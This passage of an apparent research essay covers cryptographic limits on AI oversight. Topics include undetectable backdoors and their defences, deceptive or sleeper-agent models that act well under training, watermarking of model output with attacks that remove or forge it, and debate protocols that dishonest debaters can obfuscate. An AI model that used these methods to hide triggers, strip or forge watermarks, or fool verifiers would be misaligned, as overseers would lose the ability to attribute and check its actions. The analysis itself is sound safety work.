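One possible defence is to train the suspect model a little more to try to disrupt the backdoor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* proves that this can fail, because a trainer can rebuild any network so that gradient descent, the usual training method, leaves it unchanged. The paper also considers averaging the model's answers over many noisy copies of the input. This works if the noise is much larger than the change to the input that triggers the backdoor, but a trainer who knows how much noise the defender will add can design a backdoor that uses larger changes.

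Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, remove backdoors without looking for them. They start from an old method of correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program does arithmetic modulo 100 but gives wrong answers to 15% of questions, scattered at random. To add 47 and 85, the user picks a random number such as 30, asks for 47 + 30 and 85 − 30, and then asks the program to add the two answers. If the program makes no errors, it returns 77, then 55, then 32, which is correct because 47 + 85 = 132. All three answers are right about 61% of the time, so a majority vote over many random choices is very likely to be right, even if the program always fails when asked for 47 + 85 directly.

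The defences for models work similarly. To replace the model's answer on a suspicious input, the defender queries the model on random inputs that each look like ordinary data, where the backdoor almost never applies, and works out an answer from the results. This is possible only if the correct answers follow a simple enough rule. Goldwasser and colleagues cover answers close to a linear function or a polynomial of the input, as well as a class of yes-or-no rules that includes shallow decision trees. These assumptions are about the world, so an attacker who controls only the model can't violate them. The defence needs no hardness conjecture and no access to the weights. But nobody has shown that the right reply to a request in ordinary language follows such a rule, so the method doesn't yet protect language models.

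A defender can also try to catch a backdoor when someone uses it. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) study this as a game in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*. The attacker chooses a function, then receives a randomly drawn trigger input. The attacker must produce an altered function that gives a different answer on the trigger but agrees with the original on all but a fraction ε of inputs. The defender receives either the original function with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, and must decide which pair this is.

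With unlimited computing power, the defender can keep the chance of error to ε, the fraction of inputs the backdoor affects, times the VC dimension of the class of functions, up to a constant factor. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible combination of answers. The defender repeatedly learns a new function from a small random sample of the suspect function's answers, then has the learned functions vote on the input in question. Most samples miss the altered points, so the vote usually gives the original answer. With the constants in the paper's proof sketch, if the VC dimension is 1,000 and the backdoor affects one input in a million, the chance of error is at most about 1.5%.

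The VC dimension of a neural network grows with its number of weights. For a model with 100 billion weights, the defence's bound is useful only if the backdoor affects far fewer than one input in 100 billion. A backdoor that responds only to valid signatures is easily rare enough, but the general version of the defence takes exponential time.

The defence runs in polynomial time if an efficient algorithm can learn the class of functions from examples. Christiano and colleagues prove that the class of all polynomial-size circuits has no efficient defence if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation both exist. Some defences are faster than learning. A decision tree reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, and in a tree of limited size a uniformly random input rarely needs many of them. A defender can therefore run the tree once on an input and flag it if it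 needs unusually many questions.

In *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, Gluch and Goldwasser (2025) ask whether detecting a malicious input is harder than mitigation, which means answering it correctly anyway. If every input has a single right answer, a defender who can do one can do the other, because a defender with reliable answers can flag any batch of inputs on which the model's answers differ too much from them. This comparison doesn't work for generated text, since two good models often give different replies to the same prompt. Gluch and Goldwasser construct one generative task for which they prove that mitigation needs only about √K new examples, where K is the number used to train the model, while detection fails with any polynomial number. The proof assumes encryption that allows computation on encrypted data, secure digital signatures,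 and very short proofs that reveal only that a statement is true. It also assumes an honest trainer, so it covers malicious users but not planted backdoors. Related results show, again under cryptographic assumptions, that filters much weaker than the model they protect cannot catch every harmful prompt.

### From a planted backdoor to a deceptive model

AI safety researchers worry about a deceptive model, which would cooperate when it detected signs of training and pursue other aims when it didn't. Such a model would resemble a backdoored one whose trigger is the absence of those signs, which is partly why Christiano and colleagues study backdoors. A malicious trainer's ability to hide a backdoor from every efficient inspector doesn't by itself show that a deceptive model could hide its aims in the same way. That argument needs several more premises, most of them doubtful.

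Triggers can arise in a model without anyone planting them. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes models that learned to misbehave in particular contexts as a side effect of their training data. The "sleeper agents" that Hubinger and colleagues deliberately trained in 2024 kept their triggered misbehaviour through further safety training. But a behaviour that is hard to remove may still have a trigger that is feasible to find, so this persistence doesn't show that an unplanted trigger would be well hidden.

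Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, gives a reason to doubt that training data alone could install a cryptographically hidden trigger. Suppose a secret rule decides which inputs are triggers, and the rule affects training only through the labels on the examples. If training installs the rule, it has learned the rule from those examples, so a defender with equally many labelled examples can learn it by running the same training. If no efficient method can learn the rule, training can't install it. This argument doesn't depend on any hardness conjecture.

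Kaneko tested the argument on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using triggers that made the model print a fixed phrase. When the secret was a single position in the input, the attacker's success and the defender's ability to reconstruct the rule rose together. When reconstructing the rule meant solving a close relative of LWE, both stayed at chance. However, the defender needs labelled examples of the trigger, which an overseer who has never seen a model misbehave doesn't have. The theorem also covers only reconstruction of the rule, not whether an inspector could notice that a model has a trigger.

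The 2022 theorems also assume that the malicious trainer keeps the key outside the model. When a model becomes deceptive during ordinary training, nobody outside it holds a key. If the key is in its weights, an inspector with the weights has it too, though perhaps in a form that nobody can recognise. A planted backdoor can avoid this problem by using digital signatures, because the model then needs only the public key to verify a trigger. But someone with the private key has to produce the trigger, and nobody does this when a model simply moves from testing to ordinary use. Overseers can imitate ordinary use without forging a signature, though the imitation may be poor.

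The exception is a model that waits for an event overseers can't fake. For example, it might wait until it sees the factors of a published 2048-bit number, which nobody has yet. This trigger would rely on testing being long over by the time anyone finds them. If factoring is hard, overseers can't include the factors in a test, so hardness defeats that kind of testing. A fast factoring method would let them run the test, and even without one, an inspector might notice the check in the weights.

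White-box undetectability also compares the suspect model with honestly trained ones, which is the wrong comparison for an overseer who is worried about deception and wants to know what this model will do. If ordinary training itself produces deceptive models, a deceptive model is indistinguishable from ordinarily trained models because it is one of them, whether or not lattice problems are hard.

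Overseers who trained the model also know more than the defenders in these theorems. They have the training data and can keep the random numbers and intermediate versions of the model. Christiano and colleagues note that a defender in their impossibility proof could easily find the trigger if given the key the attacker used to build the altered function. They think ordinary training is unlikely to produce the obfuscated circuits in that proof. They find it much more plausible that a trained model would be obfuscated in the looser sense that people can't work out how it reaches its answers.

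Their positive results may not carry over to deceptive models either. A defence that learns a new function from the suspect model's answers could reproduce the deception, since a similar learning process caused it. Christiano and colleagues are more hopeful about defences that examine how a model computes its answer, as in the decision-tree example, but they know of few. The worry that a model could hide aims it acquired in ordinary training therefore depends mostly on how poorly people understand trained networks and little on hardness conjectures, so disproving one would do little to relieve it.

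The theorems apply much more directly if the malicious trainer is itself an AI system. A system that writes or runs the training code for its successor could control the random numbers and keep a backdoor key in its own files. It would then be the key holder, and overseers may have only the finished model and whatever records the system left. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* suggests having the client supply the random numbers, or having several servers, at least one of them honest, generate them jointly. In either case, the trainer would then prove that it used them. This would stop the cosine and ReLU backdoors and the one in the compressing first layer, because all of them depend on the trainer choosing the random weights. A trainer who is free to design the model could still build in a signature check.

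## Watermarks that cannot be forged

In watermarking, hardness conjectures mostly help the overseer, though they hinder an inspector looking for a planted backdoor. Suppose a company finds a memo in its files telling engineers to switch off a monitoring system, and wants to know whether one of its AI agents wrote it. If the company's model puts a hidden statistical signal in everything it writes, a detector can look for that signal in the memo. The result is useful only if ordinary human writing doesn't set off the detector and nobody else, including another AI system, can write text that does.

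### How a key gets into the text

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible token, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. A watermark replaces this randomness with numbers that depend on a secret key. *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models* (Christ, Gunn and Zamir, 2023) treats each token as a series of about 17 yes-or-no choices, but the idea is easier to see with a single choice between two words.

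Suppose the model gives "big" a probability of 0.7 and "large" a probability of 0.3, and the key supplies a number u between 0 and 1. The software writes "big" if u is at most 0.7 and "large" otherwise. Since u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, "big" still comes up 70% of the time.

The detector uses the key and the text but not the probabilities, which depend on a prompt that it doesn't have. The word's score is ln(1/u) if it is "big" and ln(1/(1 − u)) if it is "large". With u = 0.25, "big" scores 1.39, while "large" would have scored 0.29. In text unrelated to the key, the average score is exactly 1. In watermarked text it is 1 plus 0.69 times the entropy of the choice, which is its unpredictability in bits (1 for a fair coin toss, 0 for a certainty). For the choice between "big" and "large" the average is 1.61. One word is weak evidence, but the excess over 1 adds up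 over a long text. If a question has only one sensible answer, there is no excess, so the answer carries no watermark.

The software can't reuse the same numbers for every response, because all the responses would then favour the same words in the same positions. Christ and colleagues let the model write the opening of each response with ordinary randomness, until the opening is unpredictable enough that no two responses are likely to share it. The software then computes the number for each later choice by feeding the opening and that choice's position into a pseudorandom function, a keyed function whose outputs no efficient algorithm can distinguish from random numbers without the key. The detector tries every place where the opening might have ended. Pseudorandom functions exist if one-way functions do, so the design needs only the weakest of the usual cryptographic assumptions.

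### Four properties

People often want several things from a watermark at once, and only some of them depend on hardness.

| Property | Meaning | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Few false alarms | The detector rarely flags text written independently of the key | Statistics |
| Undetectability | Without the key, nobody can efficiently tell watermarked responses from ordinary ones | Hardness conjecture |
| Unforgeability | Without the key, nobody can efficiently write new text that the detector attributes to the key holder | Hardness conjecture |
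| Robustness | The detector still works after a certain amount of editing | Statistics if the edits are independent of the key; otherwise partly a hardness conjecture |

Undetectability requires a limit on the adversary's computation. Christ and colleagues prove this with an adversary that tries every key. If the key has 128 bits and at least half of the marked model's responses carry the watermark, about 10,000 responses, half of them from the unmarked model, contain enough information to expose it. The only obstacle is the computation needed to test 2¹²⁸ keys. Undetectability mainly protects the quality of the text, since any efficient test that showed the watermarked responses were worse would also detect the watermark. An overseer may not need it. *Watermarks for Language Models via Probabilistic Automata* (2025) lists several well-known schemes, including one by Scott Aaronson, that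 are detectable in this strict sense.

Undetectability also doesn't guarantee protection against forgery. In the 2023 design, anyone who can run the detector has the key, so they can watermark any text they like. The proof about false alarms covers only text written independently of the key, so it doesn't rule out forgery by someone who has studied many watermarked responses.

Making a watermark robust to small edits can make one kind of forgery easier. Someone can take a genuine response, change "this is safe" to "this is unsafe", and still have the detector attribute the altered text to the model.

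### A false-alarm calculation

Suppose a detector flags a passage of 10,000 yes-or-no choices, or about 590 tokens, if its total score is above 11,000. If a human wrote the passage without knowing the key, the total behaves like a sum of 10,000 independent random numbers, each with an average of 1, so it should be near 10,000 and will typically miss by about 100. By a standard bound, the probability of reaching 11,000 is at most (1.1/e^0.1)^10,000, or about 4 × 10⁻²¹. Across a billion such passages, the chance of even one false alarm would be at most about 4 in a trillion.

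A watermarked passage whose choices used 2,500 bits of randomness would score about 11,730 on average and fall below the threshold less than once in 100 billion times. More predictable text scores lower, so the detector may miss it.

The full detector also has to allow for every place where the opening might have ended, including those that leave only a short passage to score. It therefore uses a stricter threshold and misses more watermarked text. Christ and colleagues prove that its false-alarm rate is at most L × (4/5)^λ, where L is the number of choices and λ is the length of the key in bits. For L = 10,000 and λ = 128, this is about 4 × 10⁻⁹.

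If the numbers are truly random, the first calculation is pure statistics and holds for any text, even text written by a superintelligent system, provided the writer had no information about the key. With a pseudorandom function the numbers only look random, and the proof assumes that the function is secure. But if somebody breaks the function tomorrow, the detector will still compute the same score for a given human essay, so the false-alarm rate on such essays won't change. The discovery matters only if somebody uses it to write the text. The company can also measure the false-alarm rate directly by drawing new keys and running the detector on old books.

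Independence from the key is therefore the condition to check. An essay written before the company generated the key certainly meets it, but one that quotes a page of the model's output doesn't.

### Codes that survive editing

Scattered edits ruin the 2023 watermark, because the detector needs an unaltered stretch of text to recompute the numbers. Christ and Gunn (2024), in *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes*, introduced pseudorandom codes to address this. An ordinary error-correcting code adds redundancy to a message so that a receiver can still read it after some bits have flipped. A pseudorandom code also adds redundancy, but it is invisible without a key. For each response, the software draws a fresh codeword of n bits and uses each bit to nudge one of the model's choices, so the text is a noisy copy of the codeword.

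The secret key is a list of parity checks. One check might be that bits 2, 5 and 9 of every codeword contain an even number of ones. Some bits will be wrong, because the encoder adds noise on purpose, the model's token probabilities override some nudges, and people edit the text. If a fifth of the bits are wrong, a three-bit check still holds with probability ½ + ½ × 0.6³, or about 61%, compared with 50% in unrelated text. Over thousands of checks, the difference is easy to detect.

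The false alarm rate of this design doesn't depend on any conjecture. The encoder adds a fixed random string to every codeword and the detector removes it, so each check on an unrelated text is like a fair coin toss. With 17,510 checks, about 8,755 should fail, and the detector flags a text only if fewer than about 7,233 do. The probability of flagging an unrelated text is therefore below 10⁻¹¹⁴.

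The code needs hardness assumptions to look random. Christ and Gunn consider a public matrix that anyone can use to generate codewords but that must not reveal the watermark. If LPN is hard, noisy codewords look random even to someone who has the matrix. The matrix must also hide the secret checks, and there are two ways to ensure this. A narrow enough matrix is almost exactly random, so it hides the checks, but LPN must then be hard even for attackers who run for about 2^√n steps. With a wider matrix, LPN need only be hard for polynomial-time attackers, but the planted XOR problem must also be hard.

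The planted XOR problem is to decide whether m strings of n bits are purely random or contain a planted relation among a few positions, such as bits 2, 5 and 9 always having an even sum. The first version of the paper assumed that this was hard when m is proportional to n, but an anonymous reviewer pointed out that a theorem in another paper disproves that assumption. Christ and Gunn had chosen that value only for convenience, and they kept all their results by making m grow more slowly than n. The construction that uses only LPN was unaffected.

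This is a small example of how a new assumption can fail before many people have examined it. *New constructions of pseudorandom codes* (2024) calls planted XOR "non-standard and relatively unstudied", and gives a construction that relies less on planted XOR and more on LPN. Relying on one-way functions alone would be safer, but *Black-Box Crypto is Useless for Pseudorandom Codes* (2025) shows that generic cryptographic tools, used without looking inside them, can't produce codes that survive a constant rate of random errors. Newer designs still inherit the 2024 assumptions. For example, *High-Rate Public-Key Pseudorandom Codes for Edit Errors* (2026) builds on an existing pseudorandom code to handle more kinds of editing.

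The public matrix also shows that a watermark can be undetectable and still be forgeable. Anyone who has the matrix can watermark their own text, even if they can't detect the watermark in anybody else's. A company that wanted to use the watermark as evidence of authorship would have to keep the matrix secret.

### Attacks on pseudorandom codes

Wang and colleagues worked out how secure these codes are at practical sizes. They assumed codewords of at most 2¹⁷ bits, enough for a response of 4,096 tokens at a generous 32 bits each, and an attacker who has the public matrix. The table gives the work each of their three attacks requires, in bits, so 21 means about 2²¹ operations.

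| Positions in each check | Claimed security | Finding secret checks | Exploiting repeated rows | Removing the watermark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 48 | 21 | 23 | 72 |
| 7 | 107 | 52 | 43 | 74 |
| 14 | 202 | 100 | 94 | 73 |

The claimed security is the amount of computation needed to try every possible check. Each check uses three of 131,072 positions, so there are about 2⁴⁸ possibilities. But each secret check corresponds to a few rows of the matrix that cancel when added, and an attacker can find such rows much faster by splitting the matrix in half, listing sums of rows from each half, and looking for matches. The attacker also needs only a few of the roughly 130,000 checks in the key.

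The rows repeat because the software generated each key by building most of its matrix from sums of only about 1,300 starting rows. If each new row is the sum of two starting rows, there are about 860,000 possible sums for 130,000 rows, so some rows are almost certain to be identical. The corresponding bits of every codeword then agree except for noise, and anyone can test for this agreement. With five positions in each check, about one key in 15 has this weakness. Wang and colleagues fixed the flaw by choosing the secret checks first and deriving the matrix from them, which makes key generation slower but repeated rows very unlikely.

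Their removal attack is harder to defend against. The attacker works out which bits of the codeword are already wrong and then changes only bits that are right. If 20% of the bits are wrong and an editor flips a random 20% of all the bits, some flips correct existing errors and the total rises only to 32%. An attacker who flips the same number but avoids the wrong bits raises the total to 40%, which can be enough to defeat the detector. Finding the wrong bits means solving a problem equivalent to LPN, so this part of the watermark's robustness does depend on a hardness conjecture. The attack takes about 2⁷³ operations, however many positions each check uses. Raising that number to 2¹²⁸ would require codewords of more than 2²⁴ bits, or over 500,000 tokens in a single response. Wang and colleagues considered outputs of at most 32,768 tokens.

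Using more positions per check would make the secret checks harder to find, but also more likely to fail when the text is noisy. For the code to tolerate a constant rate of errors, the number of positions per check can't grow faster than log n, so an attacker can always search for a check in quasi-polynomial time. This limits the code's security even if LPN and planted XOR are as hard as conjectured.

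In tests with a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the text watermark failed without any attack. At ordinary settings the model's choices were too predictable to carry the codeword, so the legitimate detector found nothing. The watermark began to work only when the researchers made the model's choices so random that the text became hard to read. Images have more room for a codeword, and *An Undetectable Watermark for Generative Image Models* (2024) uses the same kind of code to choose the random noise from which an image model starts. Wang and colleagues could detect that watermark too, and they removed it from between 67 and 96 of 100 test images, depending on how much they let the pixels change. They did not try to make the detector flag unrelated text.

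### Putting a signature in the text

An overseer may want outsiders to be able to check a watermark without being able to forge it. Fairoze, Garg and colleagues (2023) do this in *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models* by hiding a digital signature in the text. The model first writes a short passage in the usual way. The software hashes the passage, signs the hash with the company's private key, adds error correction, and scrambles the result so that it looks random. To hide each bit of this string, it has the model rewrite the next block of tokens until the block's one-bit hash matches, which takes about two attempts on average. Anyone with the public key can recompute the hashes, recover the signature and check it.

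Forging such a watermark means forging a signature, and a short reduction proves it. Suppose someone wants to forge signatures using a program that forges watermarks. The standard definition of signature forgery lets them have any messages they choose signed, as long as their final signature is on a new one. They run the program, and whenever it needs an example of watermarked text, they write a passage, get its hash signed, and hide the signature in the text that follows. Eventually the program outputs its own text, which the detector accepts only if it finds a valid signature on the hash of some short passage in it. If that passage appears in none of the examples, the signer never signed its hash (unless two passages happen to have the same hash), so the signature is a forgery. This method therefore forges signatures as often as the program forges watermarks.

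The proof treats the hash functions as perfectly random, which no real hash function is. It also doesn't rule out copying. The signature covers only the short opening passage, and anyone with the public key can extract the signature from a genuine response. They could then copy the opening, write new text after it, and hide the old signature in that text by the same trial and error. The detector would accept the result. Fairoze and colleagues define this as copying rather than forgery, and their design lets the company choose a longer opening. An overseer should still attribute to the model only the words that the signature covers.

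Signatures also require a lot of text. A single signature needs 3,208 tokens if it takes 400 bits with error correction, the opening is 8 tokens long, and each block of 8 tokens hides one bit. Detection is guaranteed only if twice that length survives unchanged, because each hash depends on the text before it and one altered word can scramble many later bits. The implementation uses BLS signatures, which are unusually short, but a large quantum computer could forge them. The smallest signatures in ML-DSA, an American standard designed to resist quantum computers, are 19,360 bits long and would need about 155,000 tokens.

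Christ and Gunn avoid some of the conflict between robustness and unforgeability by using two detectors. The public detector identifies the exact portions of a text that the model wrote, and nobody can efficiently forge those. The private detector tolerates editing but is not guaranteed to resist forgery. A single public detector that did both would be better, but *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (2026) reports that such watermarks exist in principle and are still intractable in practice. The paper also describes attempts to resist forgery without cryptographic proofs. In one, the software switches at random among several keys, so a forgery pieced together from many genuine responses matches several keys instead of one.

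### What a watermark proves to an overseer

If the company's detector flags the memo about the monitoring system, the match is very unlikely to be a coincidence. This holds even if every hardness conjecture is false, as long as the memo's author had no information about the key. That may be enough if the company only needs to know whether an employee wrote the memo themselves or had the model write it.

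The tiny false-alarm probability is irrelevant if another AI system might have written the memo to frame the agent, because that system could have written the text to fit the key. The company then has to rely on the signature scheme being secure and on nobody having stolen the private key. If there is a one in a thousand chance that the key has leaked, the evidence can't be much stronger than that, however long the memo is. Even a genuine watermark doesn't show what somebody asked the model to write, or whether the model was describing a plan or inventing a story.

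The absence of a watermark proves much less. The memo may be too short or too predictable to carry one, or a different model may have written it. An agent that can run its own copy of the model, or change the software that picks the tokens, can leave the watermark out. Anyone who rewrites a text thoroughly enough can remove its watermark while keeping most of the meaning, whether or not the hardness conjectures are true.

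## Debate, prover–verifier schemes and the advantage of the checker

A watermark can help show that a company's model wrote a memo, but not that the memo is true. If the model reports that some software is safe to install, somebody has to check that claim. In a prover–verifier scheme, the model (the prover) defends its answer by following a fixed procedure, and a weaker verifier, which can be a person, a program or a smaller model, decides whether to accept the answer. In debate, a second model argues against the first.

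These schemes have to be both sound and useful. A scheme is sound if the verifier almost never accepts a false answer, whatever the prover does. Soundness alone is not enough, because a verifier that rejects every answer is sound. A scheme is useful if an honest prover can get true answers accepted and the verifier does less work than it would need to find those answers alone.

A verification scheme can be sound even when the underlying problem is easy, but it then saves the verifier little work. Suppose a model gives 7 as the greatest common divisor of 91 and 119, along with the equation 4 × 91 − 3 × 119 = 7. The verifier checks the equation and checks that 7 divides both numbers. Any common divisor of 91 and 119 also divides the left-hand side of the equation, so it divides 7 and can't be larger than 7. Even a superintelligent prover couldn't get a wrong answer past this check. But the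 scheme is barely useful, because the verifier could have found the 7 by repeated subtraction with little extra effort.

### Soundness without a conjecture

Interactive proofs extend this kind of soundness to much harder problems by letting the verifier ask random questions. Suppose a prover claims that the four values of f(x, y) = 2xy + 3x + y + 1, with x and y each 0 or 1, add up to 15 modulo 101. The values are 1, 2, 4 and 7, so the correct total is 14. The verifier asks for f(x, 0) + f(x, 1) as a formula in x. The right answer is the line 8x + 3, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 14. To match its claim of 15, the prover has to send a different line, such as 9x + 3.

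The verifier picks x at random from 0 to 100. If it picks 10, the prover is committed to 93, while the true value is 83. Two different lines agree at no more than one value of x (here x = 0), so with probability at least 100/101 the prover has to defend another false claim, about a smaller sum. The verifier treats y in the same way, then computes f itself at the two numbers it picked. This is the sum-check protocol. With 100 variables, each appearing only to the first power, the sum has 2¹⁰⁰ terms but the protocol takes only 100 rounds. If the arithmetic is modulo a prime near 2⁶¹, a false claim goes undetected with probability at most about 4 × 10⁻¹⁷.

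This is statistical soundness, a guarantee that holds even against a prover with unlimited computing power. It relies on a fact about where lines cross and on the prover not knowing the random choices in advance. Adi Shamir used the same approach in 1992 to prove that IP = PSPACE. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it needs exponential time. The theorem means that a polynomial-time verifier can check the answer to any of these problems by questioning an unlimited prover.

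The protocol's usefulness does depend on hardness. If the verifier had a fast way to compute such sums, the protocol would still be sound, but there would be no reason to run it. For smaller savings, hardness can sometimes be proven, since some problems provably take more than n² steps but no more than about n³. This doesn't show that the problem an overseer cares about is one of them.

The honest prover's computation also has to be feasible, and no machine can add up 2¹⁰⁰ terms one at a time. Researchers have therefore developed doubly-efficient proofs, in which the honest prover runs in polynomial time and the verifier takes far less time. These proofs cover fewer problems, but their soundness still doesn't depend on an unproven conjecture.

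### Succinct arguments and the Fiat–Shamir attack

In the 1990s, Joe Kilian and Silvio Micali showed that proofs can be checked with much less computation if they need only computational soundness, which holds against provers who can't solve some problem assumed hard. The prover writes a long proof in a format that spreads any error across many positions, so reading a few random positions is likely to expose it. Instead of sending this proof, the prover hashes its entries in pairs, hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one short fingerprint remains. The verifier receives the fingerprint and then asks for a few entries. The prover sends each entry with the hashes that connect it to the fingerprint, about 30 of them if the proof has a billion entries.

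A prover who can find collisions can prepare two versions of an entry with the same hash and choose between them after hearing the question. The overseer is therefore safe only if finding collisions is hard. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) notes that methods derived from this one are already widely used.

Most practical versions also remove the interaction between prover and verifier. In the Fiat–Shamir method, the prover computes the verifier's "random" questions by hashing its own earlier messages. Security proofs for this method usually treat the hash function as perfectly random. In 2025 Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov showed that a standard proof system built on the sum-check protocol can accept false statements when it uses this method. The system proves statements about a program's output, and their attack chooses a program that contains a copy of the hash function.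 The program can compute the question the hash will produce and make a false output pass the check at that one point. In the example above, this would be like the prover knowing in advance that x would be 0, where 8x + 3 and 9x + 3 agree.

The attack works for any hash function and doesn't require finding a collision. The weak point is the assumption that a hash function behaves like a random one. In a blog post on the attack, *how to prove false statements part 2* (2025), Matthew Green says that such idealised models can make people confident in schemes that are totally insecure in practice. The security expert Bruce Schneier is less worried. In *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, he calls the situations affected "highly contrived" and doubts that the result will lead to real-world attacks.

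Contrived programs are a bigger concern if an untrusted AI writes the program whose output it is proving. An overseer can avoid this particular attack by drawing the random questions after receiving the prover's messages, but must then take part in every proof.

### Human judgement inside the computation

All of these methods need an exact description of the computation, such as a program's code. People use their own judgement to decide whether a contract is fair or a research plan is sensible, and nobody has the code for human judgement. Theorists treat it as an oracle, a black box that answers questions. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) points out that IP = PSPACE is false when computations can consult such an oracle.

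Suppose an answer depends on whether an even number of 1,000 human judgements are "yes". A prover can reverse the answer by misreporting one judgement, and a verifier who rechecks ten will notice only 1% of the time. Chen and colleagues avoid this problem by considering only robust computations, whose output stays the same if a small fraction ε of the judgements change. A majority vote with a clear winner is one example. They prove that a single prover can then convince a verifier who asks for roughly 1/ε human judgements, ignoring factors that depend on the protocol. If ε is 1%, that is about 100 judgements.

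They give versions with both kinds of soundness. The verifier's running time grows with the number of judgements in the original computation under statistical soundness, but hardly grows under computational soundness, which uses hashing. The hardness assumption therefore mainly makes the verifier faster, and an overseer who stopped trusting the hash function could go back to the slower version.

### Debate with unlimited debaters

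Debate deals with human judgement by adding a second prover. The original proposal, *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), has two AI systems each answer a question and then take turns making short statements before a human decides which one won. Developers would train both systems to win.

One of their examples is counting primes. Alice claims there are seven primes up to 16, when there are only six. She has to say how many are in each half of the range, and she answers four up to 8 and three from 9 to 16. Bob knows the upper half contains only 11 and 13, so he picks that half. After three more splits, Alice might be left claiming that 15 is prime, which the judge can easily refute. If the range is all numbers up to 200 bits long, the debate takes about 200 rounds, and the judge only has to do some additions and test one number.

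Irving and colleagues prove that debate with optimal play lets a polynomial-time judge settle any problem in PSPACE. Unlike Shamir's theorem, the result still holds when the computation can consult an oracle. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) adds that the judge needs to look at only about log n places in the debate.

Optimal play is a demanding assumption because, to pick the right half each time, Bob has to know how many primes it contains. The fastest method that Irving and colleagues cite takes about 2^(n/2) steps for n-bit numbers, or 2¹⁰⁰ steps for 200 bits. If Bob can't do this, Alice may win with a false count. Soundness in debate therefore depends on what the honest opponent can compute, whereas the verifier in the sum-check protocol needs no such opponent. The debate proposal relies on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and Irving and colleagues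 say that whether this is true in any particular setting is an empirical question.

### Debaters with limited computing power

Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed debates in which the honest side needs only a realistic amount of computation. Alice writes out every step of her argument, Bob names a step he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. Each debater's work is roughly proportional to the number of steps, while the judge consults human judgement only a small, fixed number of times. Bob can find any mistake by going through the steps in order. An honest debater wins even against a dishonest one with unlimited computing power, so the guarantee doesn't rely on a hardness conjecture.

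The protocol requires one debater to be honest and to predict human judgements accurately. Because people disagree with one another, in one version Alice states what fraction of people would agree with each step. If Bob disputes her figure, the judge polls people, and the poll must be precise enough that small errors don't add up over the whole argument. With the published protocol's constants, settling one disputed step takes about 20 million ratings, even for a computation whose overall result shifts no more than the individual judgements do. A constant number of judgements can therefore still be very large, though a tighter analysis would probably lower this figure.

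The main limitation is that somebody has to write out the whole argument in steps a human could check. A capable model may reach an answer through concepts and shortcuts that take an enormous number of such steps to justify. In the original proposal, the debaters avoided writing out every step by exploring only one path through the argument, as in the prime-counting example.

### Obfuscated arguments

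Exploring only one path creates a different problem, because a dishonest debater can build an argument with a flaw that neither side can find. Both know the conclusion is false, but the honest debater can't say which step is wrong. Barnes and Christiano described this problem in *Debate update* after running debates between people in 2020.

For example, a calculation can show that a number is not prime without revealing its factors. If 91 were prime, 2⁹⁰ would leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 91. It actually leaves 64, so 91 (7 × 13) is not prime. Tests of this kind are also fast for RSA-2048, a published 2048-bit number that nobody has factored.

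Suppose the dishonest debater claims that RSA-2048 is prime. To defend this, the debater divides the possible factors into two ranges and claims that neither contains a factor. The honest debater picks a range to challenge, and that range is split in the same way until one number is left. The honest debater knows that one of the first two claims is false, but knowing which to challenge at every split would amount to factoring the number. Guessing doesn't help, because the smaller factor could be almost anywhere among about 2¹⁰²⁴ numbers. A debate that follows random choices will almost certainly end at a number that isn't a factor, so the judge will see the dishonest debater make a true statement. The dishonest debater therefore benefits if factoring is hard, since a fast factoring method would let the honest debater point to the false range.

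Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate, because the honest debater could explain to the judge that factoring is much harder than testing whether a number is prime. They were more worried about the physics questions in their experiments. For all of those questions, they could construct dishonest arguments that they couldn't distinguish from honest ones. Honest arguments can also have many steps that all have to be right, and a dishonest opponent can say that there must be a mistake somewhere. Even if a judge is 99% sure of each of 100 independent steps, the chance that all are right is only about 37%.

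They concluded that with polynomial-time debaters, people can trust only conclusions in the class MA, which are roughly those with a polynomial-length written proof that a randomised verifier can check. This class is much smaller than PSPACE and close to what doubly-efficient debate achieves by writing the argument out.

### Prover–estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules so that Bob doesn't have to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, assigns each a probability. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. She gains points in proportion to his error if she is right and loses points if she is wrong.

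Suppose Alice has ten subclaims, exactly one is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob says that one is false and gives each a 90% chance of being true. If Alice picks one and says that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 if the subclaim is true, which happens nine times out of ten, and loses 0.9 if it is false. Her average gain is zero, so she does not benefit from hiding the flaw from both debaters. In longer debates, Bob's estimates in each round are also compared with his estimates from the previous round, and human judgement is used only at the end.

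These rules make it harder for an honest Alice to win. If her argument has ten steps that must all be right, Bob can make the same estimates even though none of the steps is false. Each of his probabilities is off by only 0.1, but together these errors reverse the conclusion. Alice therefore needs a stable argument. An argument is ρ-stable if changing the probability of each subclaim by at most ε changes the conclusion with probability at most ρ × ε. The ten-step argument has ρ = 10. If instead 60 of 90 studies find that a drug works, overturning 15 of the 60 at random removes the majority, and each positive study has a one-in-four chance of being overturned. Changing the individual probabilities by 1/4 is then enough to change the conclusion with certainty, so ρ = 4, however many studies there are.

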